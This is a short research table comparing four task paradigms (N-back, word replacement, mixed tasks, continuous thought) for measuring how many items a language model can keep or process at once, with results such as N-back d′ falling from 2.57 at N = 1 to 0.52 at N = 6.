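| N-back | Distance to the target, with lures | Separate tokens, compared in the current vector | Median d′ falls from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6 | Indirect, since it shows interference in one vector but gives no count |
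| Word replacement | Rules, text length and share of words replaced | Rules and text in the prompt | 37–38 rules at 95% correct, for one model in easy conditions | Little, since each replacement needs one rule |
| Mixed tasks | Up to six tasks | Examples in the context, mixed in one vector | No general maximum, but some tasks fail in sets of four | Some, but each task is at partial strength |
| Continuous thought | Points reachable in a search | One vector per step | None reached | Most direct, but the number of active points wasn't pushed to failure |
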